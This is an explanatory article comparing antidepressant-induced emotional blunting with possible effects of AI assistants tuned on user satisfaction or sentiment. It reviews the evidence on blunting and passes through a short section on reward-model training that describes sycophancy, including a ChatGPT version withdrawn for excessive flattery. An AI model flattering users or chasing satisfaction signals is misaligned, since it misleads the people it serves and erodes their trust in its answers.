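# What emotional blunting from psychiatric drugs teaches about mood-optimizing AI assistants

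## What is emotional blunting, and what is a mood-optimizing assistant?

Emotional blunting is a reduced intensity of both pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Many people who take antidepressants report it. They usually complain that joy, drive and closeness to others have faded along with the distress they sought treatment for. Conversational AI raises a similar worry. Companies tune assistants such as ChatGPT partly on what users like, and some researchers now train chatbots on estimates of how users feel. An assistant that became very good at settling people's feelings might, over months of daily use, leave them with less feeling of any kind. Whether this happens is an open question, but psychiatrists have observed the trade-off between relief and numbness for much longer than anyone has observed the effects of chatbots.

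*Quotations to support and illustrate the key themes*, the supplement to Price, Cole and Goodwin's (2009) interviews with 38 people, includes one of the fuller patient accounts of emotional blunting. It comes from a woman aged between 46 and 55 who had taken the antidepressant sertraline for more than a year to prevent a relapse of depression. Depression had filled her with guilt and shame, and when the interviewer asked whether the drug flattened those feelings, she replied that it wiped them out. She scored 12 on the Beck Depression Inventory, a symptom questionnaire, which counts as minimal depression. But she had noticed the tablets "dampening down positive things too". She felt that she was watching life happen instead of taking part in it, and she was deliberately rude to colleagues without caring at the time. She also used cannabis two nights a week, which may explain some of the detachment,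 and the study had recruited people who already blamed their drug for such effects. Her case therefore can't establish what sertraline does, but it does show what patients mean by emotional blunting.

Psychologists measure pleasant feelings (positive affect) and unpleasant feelings (negative affect) separately because one can change without the other. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomized trial of a wellbeing AI, used a questionnaire that divides positive affect into calm, well-being and vigour. Calm rose slightly among people who used the AI, vigour did not change, and the AI made no difference to negative affect. A single mood score would have hidden these differences. For the woman on sertraline, such a score could have been misleading, since a large fall in guilt can outweigh a fall in joy and make the total look like plain recovery.

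Sertraline is a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI), a common type of antidepressant that raises serotonin levels by slowing its reabsorption into nerve cells. Serotonin–noradrenaline reuptake inhibitors (SNRIs), such as venlafaxine, also act on noradrenaline. Doctors prescribe antipsychotics mainly for schizophrenia and mania, and most of these drugs block dopamine receptors.

### Blunting, anhedonia, apathy and residual depression

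Depression itself takes away pleasure, so a patient who says nothing moves her any more could be describing several different conditions. The narrative review *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment* (De las Cuevas, 2026) separates four of them by which feelings fade, when the change begins and how the patient interprets it.

| | Pleasant feelings | Unpleasant feelings | Usual timing | Patient's judgment |
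|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional blunting | Weaker | Weaker | Often after starting the drug or raising the dose | Varies; some people value it |
| Residual depression | Weaker | Still present | Persists despite treatment | Mostly negative |
| Anhedonia (reduced capacity for pleasure) | Much weaker or absent | Vary | Often before treatment | Mostly negative |
| Apathy (reduced motivation or initiative) | Present, but they prompt little action | Vary | With the illness or with the drug | Often neutral |

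Blunting can be told from leftover depression mainly by whether the patient still has unpleasant feelings. A patient with leftover depression still feels bad, and the woman on sertraline did not. Timing helps too. A young woman on citalopram, whom Price and colleagues also quoted, reasoned that recovery should have brought her feelings slowly down to a normal level. Because they had instead dropped quickly past normal into not caring, she concluded that the drug was responsible.

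Patients' views of emotional blunting vary more than the term "side effect" suggests, so it is hard to call blunting simply good or bad, whatever causes it. One respondent in *Important adverse events to be evaluated in antidepressant trials and meta-analyses* (2022), a large survey of patients and clinicians, called the numbing "vexing in good times but beneficial in bad times". De las Cuevas adds that the same person may welcome it in a crisis and resent it a year later, when the crisis is over but they are still taking the drug.

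The table is one psychiatrist's synthesis, not a validated diagnostic test, and real patients do not always fit it. *Apathy symptoms induced by low‐dose venlafaxine* (Sato, Sodeyama and colleagues, 2020) describes a 55-year-old man whose depression score fell from 22 to 10 in two weeks, while his sadness and pleasure both dulled and his motivation slipped a little. He wanted to stay on the drug because his mood was better. When his doctors doubled the dose, his motivation and emotion gradually came back, whereas the psychiatrist who made the table expects blunting to ease, if it changes at all, when the dose goes down. The higher dose may have increased the drug's effect on noradrenaline, as the case report proposes, or his depression may simply have been lifting.

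The same report calls his condition apathy, though a loss of both sadness and pleasure fits blunting better. These terms are often used loosely. *Prevalence of emotional blunting and its association with childhood adverse experiences* (Chadbunchachai, Vadhanavikkit and colleagues, 2026) uses "emotional blunting" as an umbrella term for apathy, anhedonia and lack of empathy. The narrow sense, a weakening of both positive and negative emotions, is more useful for a comparison with AI, because an assistant that removed only distress would be doing something quite different. The distinction also matters in the clinic, because a doctor who mistakes blunting for remaining depression may raise the dose of the drug that is causing the blunting.

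### The Oxford Depression Questionnaire

Researchers usually measure blunting with the Oxford Depression Questionnaire (ODQ), which first appeared as OQuESA (also written OQESA). The Oxford group that ran the interviews built it from what patients had told them. Respondents rate 26 statements about the past week from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Twelve statements concern present feelings, eight compare them with life before the illness, and six concern the antidepressant (Ma, Cai and Wang, 2021, *Emotional Blunting in Patients With Major Depressive Disorder*).

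The statements are scored in five domains, which *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part I* (Christensen, Ren and Fagiolini, 2022) describes with examples. General reduction in emotions includes "My emotions lack intensity". Reduction in positive emotions covers the loss of pleasant feelings. Emotional detachment from others includes "I care less about other people's feelings than I think I should", and not caring includes feeling "spaced out" and distant from the world. The fifth domain, antidepressant as cause, covers whether the respondent blames the drug and has thought of stopping it. Each of the first four domains is scored from 5 to 25 and the fifth from 6 to 30, so the total ranges from 26 to 130. Higher scores mean more blunting.

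Sampson, Kavakbasi and colleagues (2024), however, leave the fifth domain out of the total in *Emotional Blunting in Depression in the PREDDICT Clinical Trial*, so it runs from 20 to 100. A score of 80 is near the top of that range but well below the top of the five-domain range. There is also no agreed threshold for blunting. Chadbunchachai and colleagues class totals from 26 to 52 as minimal blunting, while *Emotional Blunting in Hong Kong Patients with Major Depressive Disorder* (2026) treats 50 or more as substantial. A score of 51 would therefore count as minimal in the Thai study and substantial in the Hong Kong one.

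A more serious problem is that the ODQ has a domain for the loss of pleasant feelings but none for the loss of unpleasant ones. Someone who feels wretched and enjoys nothing can therefore score high without being blunted in the narrow sense. Ivashchenko, Grass and colleagues (2026), in *Antidepressant-Induced Apathy in Adolescents with a Depressive Episode While Taking Sertraline*, gave the questionnaire to adolescents in hospital, most of whom had never taken an antidepressant. The median score fell from 65 to 38.5 over eight weeks on sertraline. The study had no comparison group, so the drug may have caused little of the fall, but the high starting scores show that the scale picks up depression as well as the effects of its treatment.

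The scale's makers suggested a way around this problem. In their analysis, reduced positive emotion and not caring seemed to go with depression, while general reduction and detachment seemed to go with the drug. The Thai data fit the suggested link to depression, since depression scores rose with reduced positive emotion (a correlation of 0.57) and with not caring (0.41). There is much less evidence for the link to the drug, and Sampson and colleagues present the split only as a possibility.

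The fifth domain records what patients believe caused their blunting, which is good evidence of how they understand their condition but weak evidence of the actual cause. Christensen and colleagues surveyed 752 people on antidepressants, all of whom reported blunting. About 45% agreed that the drug was in some way preventing them from feeling their emotions. But when asked directly for the cause, only 6% of those in the acute phase of depression and 10% of those in remission named the drug alone, and most named their depression. Two of the three authors worked for Lundbeck, which makes antidepressants.

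Self-report is necessary because nobody else has direct access to how strongly a person feels. But a questionnaire can miss a change that the person doesn't notice, even when a spouse does. A man on sertraline told the Oxford interviewers that he probably neglected to notice his emotions, if he had them at all. A woman on citalopram used to tell her husband that she was looking forward to things, but he heard "no excitement" in her voice. The eight statements that compare the present with life before the illness also rely on memory, which may be poor after years of depression and treatment.

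### How an assistant comes to optimize mood

A modern chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. Predicting text isn't enough to make a good assistant, so developers train the model further. They show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better, or they collect users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They use these judgments to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which replies people will prefer. The assistant then produces many replies, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant to give high-scoring kinds of reply more often. This reinforces any behavior that raises the score, including behavior the developers didn't intend.

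Ratings, preferences and thumbs-up are satisfaction signals, which show what people thought of a reply. One known hazard of training on them is sycophancy, the habit of affirming users' views or choices whether or not that is warranted. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that had become too flattering. TIME concluded that some users may prefer flattery to a challenge, and that companies seeking engagement may be tempted to supply it.

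A sentiment signal is an estimate of the user's feelings, which developers can take from text, voice or a simulated user. *RLVER* (2025) describes a chatbot that talks to a simulated person whose emotional state is a number from 0 to 100. The number changes after every reply, and the chatbot's reward is the final number divided by 100. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) uses a coarser scale of +1, 0 or −1 for the simulated user's next emotion. Its system compares several possible replies to the same message and favours those that leave the user feeling better than the others would.

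The two kinds of signal can differ. A user may rate a frank answer about a frightening diagnosis highly but feel worse after reading it, or feel soothed by a reply that didn't help. The signals also overlap in practice, and *RLVER* itself treats its emotion score as a stand-in for user satisfaction. Neither signal measures whether the person's feelings have lost intensity over the past week, which the ODQ does measure.

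A mood-optimizing assistant is a conversational AI whose training or tuning rewards user satisfaction or signs of better mood. This definition covers most general-purpose assistants to some degree, although their developers also train them on other things, such as solving math problems correctly. The concern grows as more of the reward depends on how the user feels.

### Four claims

To say that such an assistant could act like a blunting drug is to make four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

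1. Drugs that dull bad feelings dull good ones too. The name for this pattern is common dampening: the response to good events and the response to bad events shrink together. The alternative is selective relief, in which only the response to bad events shrinks.
2. This dulling costs people motivation and attachment to others.
3. Training on satisfaction or sentiment signals favours replies that would have the same result.
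4. Assistants do in fact produce it in the people who use them.

The first two claims are about medicine. Both could be true even if the comparison with AI assistants fails, since a conversation does not act on serotonin. The third is about what training rewards, and it could be true even if no user were affected, perhaps because people talk to assistants too briefly or discount what they hear.

Only the fourth concerns harm to users, and it has the least evidence. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have directly measured emotional blunting caused by an assistant. *Tool or Companion?* (2026) argues that simulated empathy and excessive validation may gradually change how users see themselves and other people, but it distinguishes mechanisms with direct empirical support from those that are still hypotheses. Studies of dependence or time spent with friends cannot establish blunting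 by themselves, because a person may rely heavily on a chatbot and see less of other people while still feeling emotions as strongly as before.

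## How common is blunting on psychiatric drugs, and do the drugs cause it?

Surveys suggest that about half of the people on common antidepressants notice some emotional blunting. The evidence that the drugs are responsible is much weaker, and the largest placebo-controlled comparison found no sign of it in the first eight weeks of treatment. Medical Xpress' *Scientists explain emotional 'blunting' caused by common antidepressants* (2023), a press account of an experiment on escitalopram and learning, nevertheless states that the drugs "cause around half of users" to feel blunted.

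### The 46% figure

Goodwin, Price and colleagues (2017), in *Emotional blunting with antidepressant treatments*, surveyed members of online consumer panels in Canada, the United States and Britain. The patients had a diagnosis of depression, had taken an antidepressant for at least two months, and were at most mildly depressed when they answered. The researchers excluded anyone on antipsychotics or mood stabilizers. The main result concerns the 669 patients who took a single antidepressant. For comparison, the researchers recruited 150 people who had recovered from depression and had been off antidepressants for at least two months.

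The researchers used one question to classify patients as blunted. They asked to what extent patients had been experiencing "emotional effects of your antidepressant", and explained that these might include feeling numbed, lacking positive or negative emotions, feeling detached, or no longer caring about things. The 310 of 669 patients (46%) who answered "mildly", "moderately" or "severely" counted as blunted. This definition is broad, because a mild loss of pleasant feelings alone would qualify. But the question was also worded as if the drug was the cause, so a patient who felt numb and blamed the illness might have answered no.

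The 310 then filled in the questionnaire now called the ODQ. Blunting scores rose with depression scores (a correlation of 0.52), so differences in depression account for about a quarter of the variation in blunting. Blunted patients who still had marked depressive symptoms averaged 49 points, blunted patients with few symptoms averaged 35, and the recovered controls averaged 26. Goodwin and colleagues took the gap between 35 and 26 as a sign that blunting goes with treatment even when depression has lifted. But patients who reported no blunting were not given the questionnaire, while controls completed it whether they felt blunted or not, so the patient group would score higher even if the drug had no effect.

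The survey is more useful on what patients think of blunting. The 310 patients rated its effect on their daily lives from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). About 37% rated it below 5, 38% above 5, and 25% at 5. People with higher blunting scores rated its effect more negatively (a correlation of −0.42), and those who gave the most negative ratings were also more depressed and anxious. Goodwin and colleagues concluded that patients may accept a low degree of blunting, or even prefer it. The sample probably makes patients' views of blunting look slightly more favorable than they are. Half of the blunted patients had been on antidepressants for seven years or more, and people who hated the numbness may have stopped treatment long before the survey.

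Two of the four authors worked for Servier, which makes the antidepressant agomelatine, and Goodwin had been a paid consultant or speaker for Servier and several other drug companies.

### Why other estimates differ so much

Surveys by the psychologist John Read and his colleagues give higher figures. Read, Cartwright and Gibson (2014), in *Adverse emotional and interpersonal effects reported by 1829 New Zealanders*, found that 60% had felt emotionally numb while taking antidepressants. Read and Williams (2018), in *Adverse Effects of Antidepressants Reported by a Large International Cohort*, put the figure at 71% among 1,431 users in 38 countries. Both teams asked about a list of 20 adverse effects. Fewer people reported a reduction in positive feelings, 42% of the New Zealanders and 60% of the international group, so the prevalence of blunting would be much lower if it were defined by that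 item instead of numbness.

Volunteers may also differ from other patients. *The interpersonal adverse effects reported by 1,008 users of antidepressants* (Read, Gee and colleagues, 2017) used a British survey that the mental health charity Mind had designed for a series of newspaper articles about side effects. Mind advertised the survey on its website and on social media, and people with side effects had an obvious reason to take part. The New Zealand team answered a similar objection in Scoop's *Emotional side-effects of antidepressants reported* by pointing out that 82% of their respondents said the drugs had helped. This suggests that the sample wasn't hostile to antidepressants, but it doesn't show that the sample was typical. A drug can relieve someone's depression and numb them too, and people who experience both may be especially keen to describe it.

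| | Who took part | What counted as blunting | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwin and colleagues | 669 panel members on one antidepressant, at most mildly depressed | At least mild emotional effects of the drug | 46% |
| Read, Cartwright and Gibson | 1,829 New Zealanders who answered an online questionnaire | "Feeling emotionally numb" | 60% |
| Read and Williams | 1,431 people who answered an online survey | "Feeling emotionally numb" | 71% |
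| Chadbunchachai and colleagues | 106 Thai patients on antidepressants, half of them in remission | Yes to one question that did not blame the drug | 55.6% |
| *Emotional Blunting in Hong Kong Patients with Major Depressive Disorder* | 87 patients about to start vortioxetine because of blunting | ODQ score of 50 or more | 91.9% |

The Hong Kong figure is high because psychiatrists referred patients who already had the problem. The Thai researchers also report a second prevalence, 89%, for the same 106 people, but it means very little because it counts everyone who scored 26 or more on the ODQ, and 26 is normally the lowest possible score.

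Estimates of apathy on antidepressants, which many researchers treat as the same thing as blunting, vary even more widely. Ivashchenko and colleagues cite a range of 20% to 92% for SSRIs. The 92% comes from a study of outpatients' charts in which 61% of the people on other antidepressants also had significant apathy, so the method apparently detects apathy in most patients, whichever antidepressant they take. Sampson and colleagues cite an early figure of 80%, but it comes from 15 patients, all of whom already had sexual side effects from an SSRI. At the other extreme, only 5.8% of 342 users brought up blunting when Read and others asked them an open question about their medication, since people are far more likely to tick a box for numbness than to mention it unprompted.

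Christensen and colleagues surveyed 752 patients who all already reported blunting, so their results don't show how common it is. The rate can't be calculated from the exclusions either, because the 3,985 people excluded, out of 5,127 invited, could have failed any of several entry conditions. The 45% who thought the drug was preventing them from feeling their emotions are a share of blunted patients, not of all patients on antidepressants. Few patients blamed the drug alone, but 27% blamed it together with their depression, and 39% had stopped the drug or considered stopping it because of its emotional effects.

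Together, these surveys suggest that about half of people on antidepressants will report at least mild blunting if asked directly. Far fewer would call it severe, and none of the surveys can show how many would have felt the same without the drug.

### Side effect or leftover depression?

Many patients feel blunted before they take any drug. If blunting during treatment is mostly a remaining symptom of depression, it should be present before treatment, fade as the depression lifts, and be about as common on a placebo. If the drug causes it, it should appear or worsen after treatment begins and ease when the dose is lowered. Each explanation may hold for different people, or for the same person at different times.

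Several findings favour leftover depression as the explanation for blunting. In Christensen's survey, 72% of patients in the acute phase rated their blunting as extremely severe, against 25% of those in remission. But the two groups hardly differed in their belief that the drug was to blame. *Antidepressants Do Not Work by Numbing Emotions* (Psychiatric Times, 2022), by the psychiatrists George Dawson and Ronald Pies, describes a study by Aşçıbaşı and colleagues that followed 98 adults for 16 weeks of treatment. Patients whose depression had remitted were less blunted than those who were still ill.

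The sertraline study of hospitalized adolescents is especially useful because Ivashchenko and colleagues measured blunting at the start. The fall in the total score over eight weeks understates the change, because most patients answered only the 20 items that do not mention a drug at admission, whereas the later totals included six more. On the same 20 items, the median fell from 64 to 32, where 20 is the lowest possible score. Blunting fell even though the typical daily dose of sertraline rose from 25 to 100 mg. By the eighth week, the median score on the six items about blunting caused by the antidepressant was the lowest possible.

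These results count against the idea that sertraline blunts most adolescents within two months. It may still blunt some, because a median can halve while a minority get worse. The study also had no comparison group, and only 88 of the original 133 patients completed the last questionnaire. About half had also received an antipsychotic, and nobody has validated the ODQ for this age group.

Leftover depression does not explain all of the blunting. Among the Thai patients whose depression had remitted, 45% still reported blunting, compared with 66% of the others. People in remission on a rating scale can still have a few symptoms, but it seems unlikely that nearly half of these patients were numb only because they were still slightly depressed. In the same group, total blunting scores were no longer correlated with depression scores. Read, Cartwright and Gibson also found that the adverse effects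 people reported were unrelated to how depressed they had been before treatment, though this is weaker evidence than it sounds because leftover depression depends on how ill people are now.

### What the controlled trials found

A placebo group is the best way to separate a drug's effects from those of the illness, but very few researchers have used one to study blunting. The main exception is Peters, Balbuena and Lodhi's *Emotional blunting with bupropion and serotonin reuptake inhibitors* (2022), which reanalysed three eight-week randomized trials in adults with depression. The researchers pooled two of the trials, which compared venlafaxine (378 patients), bupropion (389) and placebo (383). The third compared escitalopram (254) with bupropion (260).

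On average, patients in every group regained some ability to feel. No more than 6% were more blunted at the end than at the start, and the groups did not differ significantly. Roughly 20% to 25% still said they could not feel normal emotions after eight weeks. In the pooled trials, patients with more blunting also had worse depression, more suicidal thoughts and more sexual problems, but these links were almost the same in patients on placebo. A clinician who saw only the patients on venlafaxine could easily have blamed the drug for all of these problems.

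Peters and colleagues concluded that blunting in early treatment is better understood as a leftover symptom than as a side effect. That is the natural reading of their data, but the data are weaker evidence against a drug effect than the conclusion suggests. They measured blunting with one item, "inability to feel", from a standard depression scale. Because patients began the trials depressed, many were already numb. If a drug relieved the numbness of depression but also caused some numbness, the two effects could partly cancel out, and a single rating would show only the net change. The trials also lasted only eight weeks, while half of the blunted patients in Goodwin's survey had been taking antidepressants for at least seven years. No SSRI was compared with a placebo, because the escitalopram trial had no placebo group.

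Another pooled analysis, *Effect of venlafaxine on anhedonia and amotivation*, combined five placebo-controlled trials with 1,087 patients. According to Palo Alto University's summary, *Effects of Venlafaxine in Patients with MDD*, anhedonia scores improved by 2.73 points more on venlafaxine than on placebo, and motivation also improved more. The anhedonia result doesn't rule out blunting, because the score adds "inability to feel" to four other items, two of which rate sadness. A drug that only numbed people would lower their sadness ratings, which could improve their overall score.

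Comparisons between two active drugs are harder to interpret. In a double-blind trial that Dawson and Pies discuss, Corruble and colleagues gave patients either escitalopram or agomelatine. After 24 weeks the two groups were about equally depressed, but 60% of those on escitalopram reported blunting, compared with 28% of those on agomelatine. These percentages come from 45 of the 324 patients, and represent about twelve people on escitalopram and seven on agomelatine. One of the investigators worked for Servier, the maker of agomelatine. The investigators proposed that blunting is a symptom of depression that escitalopram treats incompletely. But the result would look the same if escitalopram caused blunting and agomelatine did not, and without a placebo group we can't tell which explanation is right.

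Dawson and Pies dispute the claim, which they attribute to the psychiatrist Joanna Moncrieff, that antidepressants relieve depression by numbing people. The trials count against that claim, since patients generally became less numb as they improved. But the drugs could still numb a minority of patients as a side effect, and Dawson and Pies accept that changing drugs is sensible when blunting is convincingly related to the one a patient takes.

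Goodwin and colleagues suggested giving antidepressants to healthy volunteers, because any blunting in them could not be left over from depression. The escitalopram experiment did this, but mainly to study learning. In a small placebo-controlled trial, van der Veen and colleagues (2012) found that a single dose of paroxetine made 25 healthy young women cry less at emotional films without changing their mood. Leftover depression cannot explain this result, though people can cry less without feeling less. As of December 2026, no placebo-controlled trial appears to have used the ODQ to measure whether an SSRI blunts people over months of treatment.

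### Lower doses and different drugs

The most persuasive evidence that antidepressants can cause blunting comes from patients who recovered when their treatment changed. In 1990 Hoehn-Saric and colleagues described five people who became apathetic or indifferent on fluoxetine or fluvoxamine. After a lower dose or a change of drug, four recovered completely and one improved. The patients on fluoxetine took longer to recover, which fits because fluoxetine leaves the body more slowly. One would not expect leftover depression to lift when a doctor reduces the antidepressant, or to follow the timing of the drug's elimination.

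Such cases make it likely that the effect is real in some people, but they don't show how many. Doctors tend to publish successful cases, and both doctor and patient knew that the dose had changed. In 2023, The Hospitalist reported on psychiatrist Mujeeb Shad's review of 25 studies. Shad found that doctors usually respond to blunting by lowering the dose or switching to another class of drug. He also found that the studies did not distinguish blunting caused by the drug from blunting caused by depression, so the evidence for these responses is weak.

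Improvement after a switch can be misleading. In a randomized trial, Raskin and colleagues (2012) took 423 patients whose depression had remitted on an SSRI but who remained apathetic, and switched them to either duloxetine or escitalopram. Apathy improved about equally on both drugs. It also improved in another 60 patients who stayed on escitalopram for eight more weeks. People enter such studies when their symptoms are troubling them, and some would have felt better soon afterwards anyway.

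Some psychiatrists recommend vortioxetine, an antidepressant sold by Lundbeck, for blunted patients. It works partly like an SSRI but also acts directly on serotonin receptors. Sampson and colleagues describe an earlier study in which patients who had responded poorly to an SSRI or SNRI switched to vortioxetine for eight weeks. Their ODQ scores improved in every domain. *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part IV*, from the same series as the Lundbeck-led survey of 752 patients, reports that almost two-thirds of the accompanying gain in daily functioning was a direct effect of the improvement in blunting. But everyone in the study switched, so this estimate doesn't show whether vortioxetine or something else caused the improvement.

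Later studies have the same gap. In Hong Kong, the share of patients scoring 50 or more fell from 91.9% to 73.3% over eight weeks on vortioxetine, and blunting fell along with depression. Sampson's own data come from PREDDICT, a trial that compared celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug, with placebo in patients who all took vortioxetine, so its placebo group can't show what would have happened without vortioxetine. Scores fell by about 9 points in eight weeks, mostly in the two domains linked to depression. Changes in the two domains linked to the drug were smaller, and inconclusive when Sampson and colleagues analyzed each treatment group separately. Vortioxetine may well suit blunted patients, but these studies can't show that it relieves blunting better than waiting or treating the remaining depression with something else.

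### Antipsychotics

Read and Williams found that antidepressant users who also took an antipsychotic reported higher rates of adverse effects. In the Mind survey, where 267 of the 1,008 respondents took an antipsychotic, Read and colleagues found that side effects were more severe among people who took more kinds of psychiatric drug. Among people on antidepressants alone, 27% reported harm to their work or study, compared with 69% of those who also took antipsychotics, mood stabilizers and tranquillizers or sleeping pills. These findings don't measure blunting or isolate the effect of the antipsychotic. One respondent on antidepressants alone had stopped the tablets after a bereavement "to make sure I was able to cry at the funeral". Another could not tell whether the medication or low mood was keeping them from work and friends.

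It is reasonable to expect antipsychotics to blunt feeling, because they block dopamine, which is important for motivation and reward. But schizophrenia itself can flatten emotion and reduce initiative, so a patient's account of numbness is even harder to interpret than it is in depression. Shad's review, which included studies of newer antipsychotics, found that researchers had linked blunting more often to SSRIs than to the other drugs studied. That may be because they asked about blunting more often in studies of SSRIs.

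The adolescents on sertraline show how a comparison of this kind can mislead. Those who also received an antipsychotic had a median ODQ score of 73 on admission, compared with 59 for the others. They were more blunted and more depressed from the start, which is probably why doctors prescribed the extra drug, but a survey at that point would have linked antipsychotics to blunting. By the eighth week the medians were 40 and 36, and the difference was no longer significant. A comparison of heavy and light chatbot users could mislead in the same way if people who already feel flat or lonely use chatbots most.

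## Do drugs that dull bad feelings also dull good ones?

Even when a drug has clearly improved someone's mood, it could have done so in several ways, only some of which reduce pleasure.

### Three ways to improve a mood

A drug could make a person feel better all the time, whatever happens to them. This is baseline lift. The other two ways are selective relief, which spares the response to good events, and common dampening, which does not. A simple equation separates the three:

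felt response = baseline + gain × event value

The baseline is how the person feels when nothing much is happening. The event value is positive for good events and negative for bad ones, and the gain is how strongly the person reacts. Reactions to good events and to bad events can change separately, so the equation needs two gains. If *F* is the felt response, *b* the baseline and *v* the value of the event, then

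- *F* = *b* + *g* × *v* for a good event, and
- *F* = *b* + *h* × *v* for a bad one.

Baseline lift raises *b*. Selective relief lowers *h* but leaves *g* alone, and common dampening lowers both.

Suppose someone rates their feelings from 0 to 10, with a baseline of 5 and both gains at 1. A good event worth +3 takes them to 8, and a bad event worth −3 takes them to 2. The table shows what happens if a drug raises the baseline by one point, or halves one or both gains. It also gives the person's average feeling over a bad week, when three of four events are bad, and over a good week, when three of four are good. The numbers are illustrative.

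| | After a good event | After a bad event | Average, bad week | Average, good week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Baseline lift | 9 | 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Selective relief | 8 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Common dampening | 6.5 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 5.8 |

In the bad week, all three changes raise the average by roughly a point, so a doctor who saw only the average couldn't tell them apart. Common dampening pulls every feeling toward the baseline, which helps when life is mostly bad. In the good week, it leaves the person worse off than taking no drug. That may be why some patients welcome numbness in a crisis but resent it afterwards.

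The equation leaves out, for example, that a drug might change how good an event seems in the first place and that today's mood can affect tomorrow's reactions. Depression also lowers *g* before treatment begins, so the answer depends on whether we compare the patient with how they were before treatment or before the illness. If depression cuts someone's gain for good events from 1 to 0.3 and a drug raises it to 0.6, they enjoy things more than they did before treatment but less than they did before the illness. They could truthfully say both that the drug gave them back some pleasure and that they don't feel things as they used to.

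### A week of citalopram

The clearest laboratory evidence that an SSRI can weaken both kinds of response comes from brain scans. In *Diminished Neural Processing of Aversive and Rewarding Stimuli*, a double-blind trial, McCabe, Mishor and colleagues (2010) gave three groups of 15 healthy volunteers the SSRI citalopram (20 mg a day), reboxetine (4 mg twice a day) or a placebo for seven days. Reboxetine is an antidepressant that acts on noradrenaline instead of serotonin. None of the volunteers had ever had a psychiatric disorder, which rules out leftover depression as an explanation. This was a real possibility, because the same researchers had already found that people who had recovered from depression and were taking no medication still had a weak brain response to chocolate.

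On the last day, the volunteers lay in a scanner while thin tubes between their lips delivered half a milliliter of either liquid chocolate or a strawberry drink that people find unpleasant. In some trials, they saw a picture of chocolate or moldy strawberries, either alone or with the taste. After each trial, they rated how pleasant and how intense the taste or picture was, and how much they wanted it.

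Citalopram weakened the response to chocolate in the ventral striatum, a region important for reward, and in the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex. It also weakened the response to the strawberries in the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex and in the insula, areas that react to unpleasant things. Reboxetine also reduced the response to the unpleasant strawberry taste, but it did not suppress the response to chocolate in the striatum, and it increased that response in the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex. In the brain, then, citalopram produced something like common dampening, while reboxetine came closer to selective relief.

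The volunteers' ratings of pleasantness, intensity and wanting were about the same in all three groups, and so were their moods over the week. McCabe and colleagues suggest that a weaker neural response to reward might influence behavior even when people aren't aware of it. They speculate, for example, that people on SSRIs gain weight because they eat more to make up for a weaker response to food.

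A less worrying interpretation is that the smaller change in the striatum may not mean less pleasure, since the scanner measures changes in blood oxygen. The experiment can't show which interpretation is right, and with only 15 people in each group, it could also have missed a small difference in the ratings. It shows that citalopram affects how the brain processes both good and bad things. That makes it plausible that the drug dulls both kinds of feeling, but it doesn't show that anyone felt this. The experiment also covered only a week in healthy people, so it doesn't establish what happens to patients over months. McCabe and colleagues accept that SSRIs may affect reward differently in people who are depressed.

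Other experiments on SSRIs have had mixed results. *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity* found that rewards and penalties influenced people's choices less on the drug, but it also cites a study in which two weeks on an SSRI strengthened the brain's learning signals for reward. *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood* found that SSRIs increased the influence of a good mood on how people learned about rewards, but found no direct effect on mood or sensitivity to reward. A reward lifts mood, a better mood makes the next reward seem better, and on this account an SSRI strengthens the second step. If this cycle repeats for weeks, the drug would gradually give people more pleasure from good events.

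### Acetaminophen and emotional pictures

The common painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol, or Tylenol) isn't a psychiatric drug, but earlier experiments had suggested that it eases emotional pain as well as physical pain. In *Over-the-Counter Relief From Pains and Pleasures Alike*, Durso, Luttrell and Way (2015) tested whether it also weakens pleasant reactions. They ran two experiments, the first with 82 students and the second with 85. Each student took either 1,000 mg or a placebo and then viewed 40 photographs ranging from very unpleasant to very pleasant.

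Students who had taken a single dose of paracetamol rated the unpleasant pictures less negatively and the pleasant ones less positively, and they reacted less strongly to both. To check whether the drug simply made people avoid the ends of any rating scale, the researchers asked in the second experiment how much blue each picture contained. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Paracetamol blunts both negative and positive emotions* reports that these judgments did not differ between the groups. According to Pinker, in *Less Pain, Less Joy*, Durso put the reduction higher for extremely pleasant pictures (about 20%) than for extremely unpleasant ones (about 10%).

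Way told Pinker that if one drug blunts both positive and negative emotions, it probably works through something they share. That is a reasonable guess, but one drug can also act in two places. For example, citalopram weakened responses to pleasant chocolate and unpleasant strawberry stimuli in largely different parts of the brain.

The anonymous blogger The Neurocritic disputed this finding in *Tylenol Doesn't Really Blunt Your Emotions* (2015), objecting that ratings of neutral pictures also shifted and that the drug made no difference for several kinds of picture. Lowering the gain would not change a response that was already zero, so a shift in the neutral ratings would mean that the drug changed the baseline or the way people used the scale. However, The Pharmaceutical Journal describes responses to the neutral pictures as similar in both groups.

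Later work is mixed. In *Electrocortical Effects of Acetaminophen during Emotional Picture Viewing*, Garrison, McDonald and colleagues (2021) found that a standard dose of acetaminophen did not reliably alter the brain's electrical responses to emotional pictures or negative feedback. This is the reverse of the citalopram result, where brain responses changed but ratings did not. *Acetaminophen Potentiates Fear Processing* argues that the drug may not affect every emotion the same way, because the brain handles fear quickly and through a different route.

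*A Social Analgesic?* (Mischkowski, Crocker and Way, 2019), however, reported a placebo-controlled experiment with 114 students in which acetaminophen reduced the pleasure they took in reading about others' good news. The drug did not significantly change how positive they judged the news to be, and their general mood just before reading was the same as on placebo. This looks like a lower gain for good events with no change in the baseline or in the value of the event. But Way was an author of both this experiment and the one with the photographs, so it is not fully independent support. Acetaminophen shows that a drug with no psychiatric purpose may produce common dampening for an hour or two. The effect is probably small, and we can infer little from it about what a drug does after months of daily use.

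### Antidepressants in daily life

Laboratory pictures and drops of chocolate are poor substitutes for the pleasures of daily life. In experience sampling, also called ecological momentary assessment, people carry a device that beeps at unpredictable times, and at each beep they record what they are doing and how they feel. Researchers can then estimate how much a person's mood rises during enjoyable activities and sinks during stressful ones. These two estimates are close to the two gains in the equation.

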